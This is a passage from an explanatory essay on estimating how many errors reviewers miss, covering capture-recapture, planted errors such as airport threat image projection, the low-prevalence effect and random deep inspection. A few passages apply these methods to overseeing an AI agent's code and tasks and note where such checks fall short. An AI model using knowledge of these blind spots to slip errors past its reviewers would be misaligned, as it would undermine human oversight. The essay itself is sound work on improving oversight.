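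Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the number of faults. Their inspectors looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. Separating the mistakes that many inspectors found from those that few found improved the estimates, but the totals were still too low with one way of doing this and too high with another. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a survey of the field, found that most studies favoured the jackknife but that few had applied it in practice. Crowdtesting, in which many outside people test the same software, may suit the method because it supplies more reviewers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses the overlap between testers' reports to predict the total number of bugs.

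It would take less work to ask inspectors how many of the errors they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero. This means that the high and low guesses balanced out, so any one guess could still be badly wrong. Confidence was also a poor guide in the experiment with an AI agent's code.

### Planting errors

If a manager plants errors herself, she knows how many there are and can see what share the reviewers find. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software to a proposal by Mills in 1972. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, along with 40 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, then:

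estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

Suppose testers find 80% of the errors planted in a program, along with 40 real ones. If they found the same share of the real errors, there were about 50 and about 10 remain. Musa and colleagues objected in the 1980s that planted software defects were much easier to find than natural ones. If the testers found only half of the real errors, there were 80 and 40 remain.

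The formula is also little help when reviewers hardly ever find a real error. If an airport's staff found no bombs last year, the formula would give an estimate of zero, however poorly they searched. Airports instead use planted threats to measure the staff's *hit rate*, the share of threats they detect.

*Threat image projection*, the airport software mentioned earlier, adds stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real bags. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, she examines the bag again without the added image.

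*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared detection scores on these images with results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who detected more of the projected images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

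The projected images were easier, though. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their hit rate on projected images rose to around 90% over the four years. A manager who relied on the 90% figure would expect screeners to miss one threat in 10, but they missed about two in 10 in the covert tests. The covert tests also use planted items, so they can't show how well screeners would detect a determined attacker.

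Some projected images look artificial, but this probably explains little of the difference that Buser and colleagues found. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 images from an airport to 83 professional screeners. Threats were easier to spot when they lay at odd angles to the other items, which happened in about one image in six. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Covert testers may instead have chosen harder items or better hiding places.

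Employers also need many planted errors to compare individuals fairly. In the first half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, it took 93 images per screener for about 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people rather than chance. By the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners scored so highly that their scores differed little. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues say the share should be higher than 70% if scores have consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

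### Why people miss rare errors

Planted threats may also help screeners find real ones, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In the experiment that made this effect widely known, people searched simulated X-rays of baggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

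Later experiments have replicated the effect many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a stricter *criterion*), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (their *sensitivity*) did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices in this respect.

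The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, although real threats and cancers are often rarer.

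Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets, but most failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only with short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms. In one experiment, people who could correct their answers no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that corrections helped only marginally when the search was hard. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal.

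In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed planted targets into a search task, much as airports do. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the experiment added 50 displays with a planted T, each followed by feedback, students found a larger share of the other Ts, with no noticeable increase in false alarms.

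In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, but they didn't inspect more of the display. This may explain why planting Ts didn't help students find Os. Planting only one kind of error in an AI agent's work could similarly teach reviewers to look for that kind.

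According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every decision seems to make the effect worse, which appears to contradict Becker's results. The results probably differ because, when targets are rare, feedback on every decision mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on displays with a planted target, which reminded students that targets did occur. A further experiment suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

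The participants were mostly students searching for letters, and the benefit may be smaller at work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who encounter only fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no fictional threat is present.

### Inspecting a random sample

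Neither overlap nor planted errors can reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought of and no reviewer can see. A manager is more likely to find one by having someone inspect a random sample of approved work far more thoroughly than usual, preferably with different evidence.

Suppose the inspector examines 300 pieces and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Failure rates above 1% would make a clean sample even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. A convenient approximation is:

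95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of inspections without a failure

This means that if the rate were 1% or more, the manager would get a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what she had reason to believe beforehand.

In the example at the start, the reviewers approved 9,950 pieces. If they had missed 450 errors, a random sample of 300 would contain about 14 of them, so the manager would almost certainly discover the problem. If they had missed only five, she would find none about 86% of the time. But even if she found none, the reviewers could have missed about 100 errors and caught only a third of the total. She would have to inspect several thousand pieces to show that they caught 90%.

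Sampling is even less practical for rarer failures. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inspections without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 300 will contain no failures 74% of the time. A clean sample of 300 only rules out rates above about 1%. A hospital or nuclear plant could not accept fatal errors at that rate, so the sample would be far from enough evidence that its checks were adequate.

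The calculation also assumes that the inspector catches every failure in the sample. If she caught only 39%, like the people who checked an agent's code for silent defects, the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 2.5%. If she relied on the same misleading lamp as everyone else, the clean sample would provide no evidence about the errors the lamp hides. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for inspectors who miss some defects, and argues that estimates should be more precise if two inspectors also record which defects they both found.

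Failures that occur together need a different sample from failures that are spread out. Suppose 10,000 doses come in 100 batches of 100, and the only faulty doses are the 100 in one batch. An inspector who tests 300 doses picked at random from the whole stock has about a 95% chance of including a faulty one. If she saves time by picking three batches at random and testing every dose in them, she tests the same number of doses but has only a 3% chance of including a faulty one.

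An overall bound can also hide a high failure rate in one type of work. If refunds are 1% of an AI agent's tasks, a random sample of 300 will include about three. Three successful refunds are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so a company that cares about refunds should sample them separately. It needs a new sample when it changes the agent, because the old one measured only the previous version.

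### Cost, disruption and what reviewers learn

| Method | Main cost | Disruption | What reviewers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Several people review the same work separately | Little, if the organisation already uses several reviewers | Which errors a colleague found and they missed |
| Planted errors | Making realistic errors and replacing them before reviewers recognise them | Frequent but usually brief interruptions | Whether they caught the kinds of error that someone planted |
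| Random deep inspection | Expert time and better instruments | Little for reviewers, but inspectors may need access to equipment | Which real errors got past everyone, if the sample contains any |

Having reviewers check the same work costs least where several people already do so, as in some software inspections. Elsewhere, the organisation has to pay for at least four reviewers, and the estimate of missed errors may still be too low.

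Planted errors give the fastest feedback, but they have to be safe. An airport can remove a fake bomb from a screener's X-ray image at once. An industrial plant that deliberately closed a safety valve would create the danger it was trying to prevent, so it would have to put the error in a simulator or a training copy of the records, where staff may behave differently.

A random sample needs about the same number of inspections whether the organisation completes 10,000 tasks or a million, so large operations, such as companies that run AI agents, can inspect a smaller share of their tasks. Inspectors cannot check some outcomes afterwards, such as an injected dose, so the organisation has to select cases at random beforehand and have an inspector present.

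An organisation can also use one method to improve another. For example, if a deep inspection shows that reviewers keep missing cases where one class starts exactly when another ends, the manager can plant more errors of that kind. She would learn more about the reviewers from their hit rate on those errors than from their hit rate on errors she had invented.
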